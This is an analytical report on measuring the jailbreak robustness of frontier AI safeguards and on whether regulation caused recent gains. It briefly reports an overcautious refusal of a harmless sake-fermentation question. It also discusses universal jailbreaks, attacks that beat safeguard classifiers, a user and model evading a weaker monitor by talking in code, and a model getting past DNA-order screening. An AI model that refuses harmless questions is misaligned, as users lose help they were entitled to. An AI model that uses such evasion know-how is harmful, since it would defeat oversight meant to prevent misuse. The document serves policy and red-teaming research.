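Access to the old system is harder to provide because the developer would have to keep the model running together with its classifiers, monitor and settings. Old safeguards have known weaknesses, so the developer should open the archived system only to vetted testers. Even then, the developer could not fully restore account monitoring, which depends on staff, a user's history and what the company knows about current threats.

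Testers may also not know what the old system was. Developers change safeguards after launch, and testers can't tell when from a model's public name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies decide on their own when to update safeguards after someone reports a jailbreak. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that its thresholds for acting against accounts differ between products and will keep changing. A tester who attacks the "same" model in March and June may therefore be attacking two different systems. Fast, quiet fixes are still often the right choice, since announcing a weakness could help attackers.

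Developers could give every version of the whole safeguard stack a dated label without describing what changed, so that outsiders could at least tell which results belong together. If developers refused, testers could run a small fixed set of attacks every month and look for sudden changes in the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, they would need about 350 independent attempts each month. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700, so this method works badly for the systems that are hardest to attack.

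Repeated attacks can also change the safeguards a tester sees. OpenAI applies a more conservative refusal setting to accounts it considers high-risk. A tester who uses one account for months could therefore record an improvement that ordinary users did not get, and one who keeps opening new accounts would not measure the protection that account history provides.

### Running old and new attacks side by side

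A simpler design doesn't need an archive. When a new model comes out, the tester runs both last year's and this year's attacks on it. In the worked example, last year's attacks succeed 10% of the time on the new model and this year's succeed 40% of the time. With last year's published figure of 60%, the tester can calculate one of the two splits. The tester repeats this comparison at every release and links the results into a chain, as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes.

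In its internal testing of Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also started a new round with its latest attackers. If it published success rates for both, on the same system and with the same grading, outsiders could begin to separate changes in the safeguards from improvements in the attacks.

If a developer has reproduced and fixed every old jailbreak, its new model should score almost perfectly on a rerun of those attacks, but that score is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks the developer has not seen. To reduce this bias, the tester could also run the new attacks on the old model before the developer withdraws it. Companies often offer both models for a while, so this may need no special arrangement, provided that the developer has not upgraded the old model's safeguards.

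The old and new tests also have to overlap before the old one becomes too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has results for its older prompt-injection tests and, since August 2026, for GPT-Red. OpenAI then dropped the older tests for Astra because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000 on the connector test, so that test can't show how a change on the old scale corresponds to a change on the new one. The search and function-calling test would have worked better, since Sol still failed 9% of it.

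Errors build up along a chain. If each link has an independent margin of error of five points, a chain of five links has a margin of about 11 points. A regulator could use the method to judge a change over one or two years, but small yearly gains would soon become impossible to distinguish from error.

### Secret attacks

Developers can't train against attacks they never see, which is why Gray Swan uses private test items and OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training.

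A secret set of attacks loses some of its value the first time a tester uses it on a commercial system, because the test sends every attack to the company that runs the system. The company's monitors are built to notice such prompts, and its staff may turn them into new training examples without knowing they came from a test. The company could promise to delete the logs, but deleting them would weaken the account monitoring that the test is supposed to cover.

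Testers could measure how much of the apparent progress comes from blocking particular attacks. They could, for example, prepare 1,200 attacks of similar strength and divide them at random into six batches of 200. They would then test each release on one batch that the developer has already seen and one that it has not. If the attacks succeed 15% of the time in the seen batch and 40% in the fresh one, the 25-point gap is an estimate of that effect. With batches of this size, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 8 points.

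Keeping the six batches secret would protect a series from patching, but they would all date from the same year, so by the sixth release the "fresh" attacks might be well behind what real attackers use. Secrecy would also prevent other researchers from checking whether the attacks were any good or the batches equal, so an independent auditor would have to look at them.

### Fixed budgets and effort curves

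Testers could instead let the attacks change but give every attacker the same budget of hours, queries or computing power. This prevents a developer from looking better only because its testers gave up sooner. But it doesn't hold attacker skill constant, because both people and automated attackers get more done with the same budget as they improve.

Nasr and colleagues object to low computing budgets for a different reason. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it within 24 hours, and that capping computing power makes weak defences look strong. Their objection holds if the claim is that nobody can break the defence. But a misuse rule can do some good with a weaker safeguard, because a novice may have neither the cluster nor the patience. The budget still has to match a realistic attacker, and one person who spends the money can share the jailbreak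 with people who could not have found it.

A curve of success against effort also shows how safeguards behave under more pressure, which a result at a single budget can't show. OpenAI reports Astra's adaptive jailbreak results this way, counting the model as successful at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it resists all $n$. Gray Swan's prompt-injection results cover one, 10 and 15 attempts.

With curves of success rate against number of attempts, models can be compared by the effort an attack takes instead of by percentage points. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's 15-attempt figures would mean that an attacker needs about 53 attempts on Astra to reach the 27.0% success rate that 15 attempts achieve on Sol, or about 3.5 times as many. Some scenarios are easier than others, so the true multiple could be different. A full curve would show it without assuming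 equal, independent chances.

Measuring effort can also make the two causes easier to separate. Suppose that, with last year's methods, a red team needs 5 hours on average to break the old system and 40 to break the new one. This year's methods halve both times, to 2.5 and 20 hours. With either year's methods, the new safeguards make the work take eight times as long. The published series would rise only fourfold, from 5 hours to 20, because the faster methods offset part of the safeguards' effect. Real results will be less tidy, because a new method may defeat one system's classifiers and do nothing against the other's.

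The main obstacle is expert time. With ten searches for each of the four combinations, this example would take 675 hours, more than four times what the EU Code's 20-day guideline would give one full-time tester. Automated attackers could save some of that time, as long as the developers under test had not trained their models against them.

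## Did rules cause the changes, or did something else?

Running old and new attacks side by side can show that a developer's safeguards became stronger, but not why the developer strengthened them. The clearest gains so far have been in biology, and they began before any of the four laws applied. Company policies, new classifiers and help from government testers explain those gains better than the laws do. The laws may have contributed to later gains, but nobody has published the measurements that would show whether they did.

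### The order of events

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic runs a bounty on its prototype classifiers | Safeguard |
| Summer 2024 | The EU's AI Act becomes law | Law |
| 3 February 2025 | Anthropic announces its classifiers | Safeguard |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Law |
| July 2025 | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" in biology | Safeguard |
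| 2 August 2025 | The EU duties begin to apply | Law |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Law |
| 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI publishes its comparison of four developers | Test |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine | Law |

The "High" level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI applied the level to ChatGPT agent the month before the EU duties began.

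The UK AI Security Institute dates the two biology systems, which took 10 minutes and over seven hours to break, to 2024 and 2025. If one came out in each year, the second came out by about the end of June 2025, because they were six months apart. The whole fortyfold difference would then have arisen before the EU duties applied.

Anthropic's newest classifiers and OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra came after August 2025, so the EU rules could have contributed to them. But neither company has published a test of those systems that matches one from before that date.

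### Could developers have acted in anticipation?

Companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect, so the law could still have caused a gain that came earlier. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that developers need to start work on safeguards about a year before a production model needs them, because it takes that long to improve them with feedback from outside testers. On that schedule, a company that wanted to comply in August 2025 would have started in about August 2024, just after the Act became law, and could have had early results by spring 2025.

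The dates alone don't show whether the EU AI Act prompted Anthropic's work on safeguards. If a year of work preceded its February 2025 announcement, the project began in early 2024, before the Act became law. But EU negotiators had agreed on the outline of the Act in December 2023, so a cautious company could already have been preparing for it.

The theory that developers acted in anticipation of a law also risks being impossible to disprove, because any improvement since the law's first draft can be credited to it. To be testable, the theory has to predict something besides early progress, such as which subjects developers would work on. The EU Code puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under a single heading, so a developer preparing for it should have worked on all four. According to Gleave, developers all began with biology, where many of their voluntary commitments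 were focused. In FAR.AI's test, almost a year after the duties began, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted its biology attacks but not its chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

That pattern fits the voluntary commitments better than the Code, but it isn't decisive, because biology may also be the easiest place to start. Gleave points out that experts have sorted biology questions into fairly clear tiers of danger. For chemical weapons, the agents' names appear in international conventions, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. A company preparing for the law might therefore also have started with biology.

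Internal records would be better evidence, and a regulator could ask for them. For example, a 2024 budget request that gave Article 55 as the reason for hiring classifier staff would directly show that the developer was acting in anticipation of the law. An unexpected delay to a legal duty would provide another test, since a developer that was acting because of the law should then slow its work or move staff elsewhere.

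### Company policies and new technology

Anthropic worked on its classifiers under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In announcing them, it said it hoped they would let it safely deploy models that had crossed the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. The announcement does not mention a legal duty.

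Thresholds of this kind explain both why the changes concerned biology and when they happened. A developer following them would strengthen its biology safeguards when its models become good enough at biology to be dangerous, regardless of when laws take effect. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent fits this pattern. Two companies are a small sample, but they are the two whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

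Voluntary and legal pressure are hard to separate, however. Some of the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul may have done so partly to head off legislation. Anthropic is a poor example because it published its policy in 2023, before Seoul. But the prospect of a law could have influenced companies that wrote their first framework afterwards, even if no law yet bound them.

New technology probably mattered as much as policy. An update made Anthropic's prototype practical, though it still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Before that update, developers under a rule that required such strong protection would have had to break the rule or ship a product that refused a large share of harmless questions.

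But having the technology available was not enough to make every company's models secure. Gleave says that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their general approaches, but that details such as how to train a detector depend on each company's own model and software. More than a year after Anthropic's first paper, FAR.AI could still break Google's and SpaceXAI's models by combining mostly known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology" and attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

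### Government testers and commercial pressure

Governments helped in ways that didn't depend on any rule. Besides its work on OpenAI's models, AISI found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and helped the company fix them, according to Davies. Anthropic also credits the institute, under its earlier name, with attacking prototypes before the February 2025 announcement. Government testers therefore worked on several of the systems where robustness improved, by agreement with the companies.

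Nobody has measured how much difference AISI's help made. AISI could estimate it by withholding from the company some of the attacks it finds in each round. If the withheld attacks also stopped working after the company's fixes, AISI's help would have done more than fix the specific weaknesses it reported. This would leave known weaknesses open for a while, so AISI could only do it before release.

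There is less evidence that commercial and reputational pressure caused the changes, partly because such pressure can push in either direction. Businesses may prefer a supplier whose model won't embarrass them, but they also dislike refusals. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Anthropic can be that cautious in biology, but it would lose much more by doing the same in cybersecurity, because malicious code can look a lot like ordinary systems code and coding tools bring in much of its revenue.

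Commercial pressure may explain why biology safeguards are stronger than cyber ones, but it is a weaker explanation for why biology safeguards improved at all. Fear of a bad public ranking can't explain the early gains, because FAR.AI didn't publish its comparison until July 2026. Before that, developers mostly compared each model with their own previous one.

### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

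If smarter models were harder to fool, safeguards would improve even without rules or company policies. AISI checked this by comparing each model's general ability with its resistance to attack. It measured ability with GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. To measure resistance, it took attacks that people had devised in the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition described in a joint paper with Gray Swan, selected ones that covered a range of malicious requests, and recorded how often they succeeded against each model.

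It then measured how closely the two were related, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the robustness of model $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the robustness a straight line predicts from its capability, and $\bar{y}$ is the average robustness. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that capability predicts robustness perfectly, and an $R^2$ of 0 would mean that it doesn't predict robustness at all. AISI found an $R^2$ of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

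The $R^2$ of 0.097 is good evidence against capability as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. In a sample of 20 models, for example, that correlation would be compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.66. The comparison also mixes companies that invest heavily in safeguards with companies that don't, so capability might improve robustness within each company but correlate only weakly with it across all of them.

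Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. In an example from AISI, a user and a model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. The developer then has to improve the monitor just to keep the same level of protection.

A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, scored models on both capability and security. The latest flagship models had average capability scores between roughly 38% and 53%, while security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but only 46.58 on security. Because the flagship models differ so little in capability, the comparison is a weak test of whether a large jump in capability would improve security. It does show that companies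 with similarly capable models can have very different safeguards.

Differences within one model are even harder to explain with the capability theory. AISI's experts took about 30 times as long to break one model's biology safeguards as its safeguards against other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, but its developer had put different amounts of work into each subject, and some subjects may also be easier to defend.

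### Different results under the same laws

California's law has applied to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI since January 2026, and all four have to meet the EU's duties for their most capable models. Yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the companies' models and none on the other two's. Because the same laws cover all four companies, they can't by themselves explain the difference.

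This doesn't show that the laws had no effect. A rule could double the time needed to break every company's safeguards, for example from 10 hours to 20 at one and from 30 minutes to an hour at another. The first company's safeguards would still take 20 times as long to break as the second's, even though the rule had worked at both. FAR.AI's results show that the laws had not brought all four companies up to a common minimum by July 2026. To find out whether the laws had improved anything, one would need to know how much each company's safeguards had changed.

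The rules also differ between companies. California's law requires each company to follow the framework it wrote for itself, so large differences between companies may be legal. Companies can sign only part of the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it in 2025, while xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains the requirement on jailbreaks, so the partial signature probably doesn't explain Grok's results.

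Weak enforcement is a better defense of the EU rules, because FAR.AI published its results four days before the Commission could fine anyone under these duties. If companies respond mainly to fines, and new safeguards take about a year to build, the fairest time to judge the rules would be the second half of 2027.

### A before-and-after series

The obvious way to look for an effect is to follow one measure for several releases before and after a rule takes effect. The analyst shouldn't simply compare the averages, because robustness may already have been rising. A better model is

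$$\log_2 H_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$H_t$ is the number of expert hours needed to break a release at time $t$. The logarithm counts doublings, and $b$ is the number of doublings per unit of time under the old trend. $D_t$ is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The rule's apparent effect is $c$, the number of doublings beyond what the old trend predicts.

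Suppose five releases, six months apart, take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to break, and the rule takes effect after the third. The average rises from about 2.3 hours before the rule to 12 after it, but $c$ is zero because the time was already doubling with each release. If the last two releases had taken 16 and 32 hours, $c$ would be 1.

Even then, $c$ would include the effects of everything else that happened at about the same time. A new type of classifier, a model that crossed a company threshold or a round of government testing would all look like an effect of the rule. With fewer than five releases, the analyst could also hardly tell a break in the trend from one unusual model.

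### Comparing covered and uncovered misuse

A second design compares misuse that the rule covers with misuse that it doesn't, so that advances affecting all safeguards equally cancel out. Suppose that breaking a model's safeguards against covered misuse took 1 hour before the rule and takes 8 hours after it. For uncovered misuse, the time rose from 1 hour to 2. Then

$$\text{extra doublings} = \log_2\frac{8}{1} - \log_2\frac{2}{1} = 3 - 1 = 2$$

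If the covered safeguards had improved only as much as the uncovered ones, they would now take 2 hours to break. They take 8 hours, so the rule appears to have quadrupled the time.

The result assumes that both kinds of safeguard would have improved equally without the rule. Anthropic's early classifiers, which covered only these weapons, suggest that they would not have. Biology safeguards were already improving faster before August 2025. If safeguards against covered misuse had been gaining one more doubling than those against uncovered misuse in each comparable period before the rule, the rule could account for only one of the two remaining doublings.

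Developers may also choose the same priorities as lawmakers on their own, since both worry most about the worst harms. This could now happen with cyberattacks, where Gleave says developers are highly motivated to improve their safeguards, partly because of attention from the US government. The EU Code covers large cyberattacks, so measuring its effect by comparing cyber safeguards with those against small-scale fraud would also count improvements that companies made for these other reasons.

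Spillover can bias the answer in either direction. A developer that builds a classifier system because of a rule might later use it against fraud too. If uncovered misuse would otherwise have stayed at 1 hour, the rule caused its rise to 2 hours, and the calculation above should have given three doublings instead of two. The developer might instead move staff from fraud to weapons. Safeguards against uncovered misuse would then improve less than they would have without the rule, and the comparison would overstate the rule's effect.

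Improvements can also spread between companies. Gleave would like developers to share the examples they use to train refusals, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. That would probably make models safer, but it would also spread a rule's effects to companies the rule doesn't cover, so those companies would no longer be a clean comparison group.

The result could also be due to luck. If an expert has a constant chance of success per hour, one search for each of the four numbers in the example would give a margin of error of about seven doublings. Ten searches for each would cut the margin to about 1.8 doublings. The estimate of two doublings would then barely exclude zero, and the true effect could be anything from a 1.1-fold to a 14-fold increase. The 40 searches would take about 120 hours of expert work, which is feasible. But more searches wouldn't make up for having only one model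 before the rule and one after, which is too few to show how much the gap between subjects normally changes from one release to the next.

This design may be best suited to a risk that the law covers but developers have neglected. Gleave suspects that chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives were never a top priority for some companies. Signatories of the EU Code must always assess the risk from chemical weapons, but not from conventional explosives. In July 2026, FAR.AI could cheaply break the safeguards on Gemini and Grok for both. If the threat of fines works, these companies' chemical safeguards should become stronger than their explosives safeguards by late 2027. One classifier might catch both kinds of request because the chemistry overlaps, so even an effective rule might produce only a small gap.

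### When poor results don't count against a rule

A rule can be effective even if safeguards don't improve after it is introduced. Suppose a developer's safeguards take 8 hours to break in both 2025 and 2027, tested with the same methods. Without the rule, competition for customers might have led the developer to loosen them until they took only 2 hours to break. In that case, the rule would have prevented a 6-hour drop.

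This argument needs to be tested as strictly as the one about anticipation, because a rule's defenders could use it to excuse any disappointing result. They would have to show that safeguards weakened where the rule didn't apply. If the same company's safeguards against misuse the rule didn't cover fell from 8 hours to 2, that would support their argument. If those safeguards also stayed at 8 hours, they would have no evidence that the rule prevented a decline.

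Reported failures are an even less reliable guide. The number of jailbreaks reported in a year is roughly

$$\text{reports} = J \times f \times r$$

where $J$ is the number of jailbreaks that exist, $f$ the share that somebody finds, and $r$ the share of those that the finder reports. Suppose there are 100 jailbreaks before a rule, people find 10% of them, and 30% of the finders report them. That gives 3 reports. The rule then leads the developer to fix weaknesses until only 60 jailbreaks remain. It also requires more testing, so people find 25% of them, and a new reporting channel raises the share reported to 60%. There are now 9 reports. A newspaper could accurately report that failures had tripled, although the number of weaknesses had fallen by 40%.

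Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a lack of reporting channels, so $r$ could change a lot. If a rule required companies to accept jailbreak reports, the number of reports would probably jump in the first year, partly because researchers would submit jailbreaks they had known about for months.

Rules can also reduce the number of reports without making anything safer. A company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework may promise less testing in the framework's next version, or define a reportable jailbreak more narrowly. A fall in the number of jailbreaks found per 100 hours of testing, using a fixed definition, would be much stronger evidence that safeguards had improved than a fall in total reports.

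### The case for binding rules

The export controls on Fable 5 are the best evidence that a binding government action can change a safeguard. The US government lifted them after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The order, the new classifier and the government's approval came so close together that coincidence is unlikely.

It is less clear what would have happened without the order. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, and Anthropic would probably have done something about this one. The order may mainly have made the fix faster and stricter. The order also dealt with one reported technique. A company can block such a technique in days or weeks, but Gleave estimates that building robust safeguards in a new subject takes about a year.

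The episode also doesn't show that governments should regulate this way. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), since no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. A published rule with an achievable standard would avoid that problem, but it might put less pressure on a company than the loss of its main product.

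Gleave argues more broadly for binding rules. He doesn't think companies can be relied on to regulate themselves, and he wants outside bodies to set standards. His main evidence is the gap between developers in FAR.AI's test. He also finds that companies disagree about what is serious. One developer may treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another tells FAR.AI that fixing the same kind of problem is not on its roadmap.

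Gleave doubts that companies will resolve this among themselves. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers notify each other before training models whose reasoning people can't read. Even that met resistance, because companies feared revealing trade secrets. He concludes that a third party will probably have to be involved.

Gleave also has a professional interest in the EU rules. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests released models for the EU's AI Office, and he is an expert on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. Mandatory outside testing would create more work for organisations like his.

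The EU and California rules already applied when FAR.AI found the gap, so its results support stricter or better-enforced rules, not the view that the existing ones were working. The results also pose a problem for defenders of voluntary effort. Voluntary effort probably produced most of the gains up to mid-2025, since it came first and focused on the subjects the companies had chosen. But by July 2026 it had produced safeguards that could withstand FAR.AI's attacks at only two of the four companies, and companies can later weaken safeguards they strengthened voluntarily.

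## Can safeguards get stronger while misuse risk stays the same?

Misuse risk could stay the same even if a rule made one company's safeguards much harder to break. Attackers might move to another model, or the company might have strengthened its safeguards only on the subjects that testers check. The blocked answers might have been useless anyway, or the safeguards might stop only the attacks on a published list. But even safeguards that attackers eventually get around can reduce harm if they hold long enough for other defences to catch up.

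### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and will help. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, people attacked 24 models. According to Gray Swan, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If every attempt on a given model were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need on average about 330 attempts to break Terra and about nine to break Nemotron.

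*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses can simply try the next. Test results like these show that switching would be easy, but not how many attackers do it. Suppose a stronger safeguard stops some people who would otherwise have caused harm. If a share $d$ of them switch to another model, which gives them a fraction $q$ of their original chance of success, then

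$$\text{share of harm prevented} = 1 - dq$$

If 80% of blocked misusers switch to another model that is half as useful to them, the safeguard prevents 60% of the harm. If the other model improves until it is 90% as useful, the prevented share falls to 28%, even though the safeguard is as hard to break as before.

For cyberattacks, $q$ has probably been rising. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a July 2026 analysis by AISI, which found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The gap was about seven months in simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.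 AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen little progress in defending open-weight models, even in academic work, because users can remove the safeguards. Yet when AISI timed its experts, they took about as long to break open-weight models as poorly defended closed ones. An attacker may therefore do better with a poorly defended closed model if it is more capable. But a regulator can press a company to fix a closed model, whereas nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

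To judge whether stronger safeguards reduce misuse risk, researchers should track both the most and least protected models that can do a given harmful task. If three such models take 10 hours, 5 hours and 10 minutes to break, doubling the time for the first two does nothing to stop an attacker who knows about the third.

### Strengthening only the subjects that testers check

A model's safeguards can be much stronger in one subject than in another, partly because developers build classifiers for particular subjects. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block ransomware, other malware and data theft, but not fraud, scams that don't involve malware, or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. A test of the cyber classifiers would therefore not measure how well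 Fable 5 resists use for fraud.

Public tests can also influence which risks developers work on. Gray Swan's tracker has nine risk areas, including chemical and biological ones, but no separate area for radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Scale AI's Fortress covers all of these weapons, along with terrorism and financial crime. A developer that cared only about its place on the tracker could neglect safeguards against nuclear and explosive weapons with little effect on its ranking.

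Whether the risk stays the same depends on what attackers do when a safeguard stops them. Someone who can't get help with a pathogen might ask about explosives instead, and the number of attacks might not change. But the expected number of deaths could still fall a lot, because the worst biological attacks could kill far more people than explosives could. That is a good reason for developers to start with biology and to report results by subject, since in an average, blocking a scam would count as much as blocking a pandemic weapon.

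### Answers that don't help the attacker

Most jailbreak tests count harmful answers without checking whether they would work. If a developer blocks jailbreaks that only ever produced wrong instructions, its attack success rate falls but nobody is safer. The opposite error is more worrying, because a lower success rate can hide a higher risk if the remaining answers have become more useful:

$$\text{useful answers} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of answers that would help}$$

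Suppose attacks on an old model succeed 40% of the time, and 10% of the resulting answers would help a novice. Attacks on the new model succeed only 10% of the time, but 60% of the answers would help. The attacker then gets useful help in 4% of attempts on the old model and 6% on the new one, even though attacks on the new model succeed a quarter as often.

AISI's tests suggest that the share of helpful answers has risen. It grades AI-written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. In another study, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. A feasible protocol does not guarantee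 a successful experiment, but AISI also reports that novices have completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Some correct answers have little practical value. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether models can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A version of Sol without refusals or filters usually got past one commercial screening program and set a new high score. The score alone would overstate the danger, because the model relied on a known method that would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out.

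Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published after Fable 5's return, handles this better. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. The reduction would probably be small for AISI's universal jailbreaks, since they extract information almost as accurate as an unrestricted model's.

### Training against a published list

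Once testers publish their attacks, a developer can pass the test by training its classifiers on them. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard encourages this to some extent, because it defines the attacks a leading model should withstand.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. A fixed list can therefore miss serious weaknesses even when the developer hasn't seen it. FAR.AI published its standard about three weeks after Sol's general release, so these results aren't evidence that OpenAI trained Sol for the test. Later models will be harder to judge because their developers have had time to study the standard.

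Blocking known attacks still helps against novices. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a simple web search. But if a law required developers to block a published list of attacks, they would have a stronger reason to train for that list, and their scores would become less informative.

Scale AI has published 500 of Fortress's roughly 1,010 adversarial prompts and also uses private prompts. Separate scores for public and private prompts would help detect this kind of training. With about 500 prompts in each group and a failure rate near 20%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five points. If the two groups were equally difficult, a model that did ten points better on the public prompts would probably have been trained on them or on something similar.

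### What a delay is worth

AISI accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. As algorithms and computing improve, developing a model with any given ability becomes much cheaper, so more developers can build one. It then becomes very hard to ensure that every such model has good safeguards.

AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models are still worthwhile because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. This delay can create what researchers sometimes call an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or expect an ability and when attackers can use it in practice. During the buffer, governments can strengthen rules, defenders can use the same models, and society can become more resilient.

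The benefit of delaying misuse depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose safeguards stop 54 hackers from using a new AI ability, and all 54 wait six months for an open-weight model that has it. If nobody prepares, all 54 attacks succeed and the safeguards have only postponed the harm. If software companies fix enough flaws in those six months to stop half the attacks, 27 succeed. If the wait is four months and the companies have time to stop only a third, 36 succeed.

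Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so safeguards on closed models can give defenders roughly that much time, at most, to prepare for cyberattacks. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders an opportunity that may narrow as models improve. In biology, a few months may achieve less, because stockpiling vaccines or persuading every DNA supplier to screen its orders probably takes years. But some biological defences could improve faster. For example, the company whose screening program Sol evaded might be able to fix it before a downloadable model can evade it too.

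A safeguard that AISI's experts can break in hours could still provide months of protection, but only if few attackers have that much skill, those who succeed don't share their method, and the developer quickly fixes whatever becomes public. A single universal jailbreak posted online could end that protection early, so the speed of fixes may matter as much as the number of hours experts need to break the safeguard.

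A misuse rule is better judged by how many months passed between the first protected model with a dangerous ability and the first cheap model that had it without safeguards, and by whether defenders used those months, than by whether the ability eventually spread. It would probably spread under a good rule too. The robustness of a two-year-old closed model hardly matters once attackers can download an equally capable one.

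A shorter buffer can also cancel an improvement in safeguards. If attackers try at a steady rate, stopping 60% of attempts during a ten-month buffer prevents as many as stopping all of them during a six-month buffer. A regulator could therefore see the safeguards of leading models become perfect and still get no more protection from them, because the buffer had shrunk.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

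The alternatives open to attackers also affect how developers grade jailbreaks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cyber jailbreaks, should help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. The Forum plans to test the draft on different jailbreaks, and comments are due by 21 December 2026.

The table shows what the lowest and highest marks mean for each of the framework's four scores, according to Tom's Hardware.

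| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

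Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The Forum adds the scores to get a final rating from low to critical, but a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is outside the framework's main concern, however easy it is to use. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

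Suppose a jailbreak gets a 2026 model to find serious software flaws and, separately, to write malware. Suppose also that the developer never fixes the jailbreak and still sells the same model in 2028.

| Score | 2026 | 2028 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 | Free models can now do the same |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | No change |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | No change |
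| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | Someone has published the technique |

The sum falls only from 9 to 8, but the zero for capability gain changes the jailbreak's rating from serious to routine. The safeguards are as weak as they were in 2026, and the technique is easier to find. A chart of average ratings could therefore show steady improvement even if no developer had strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic's earlier draft, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar, uses the example of Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today gets a zero, because every scanner already detects it. Anthropic explains that the model's behaviour is the same and only the baseline has moved.

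The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes that a static baseline gives consistent results but could hold back a careful developer while others release models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that but may permit "risk creep". For example, if each of five releases gave attackers 10% more ability than they already had, each increase would look minor, but the total increase would be 61%. The Forum left the choice of baseline open.

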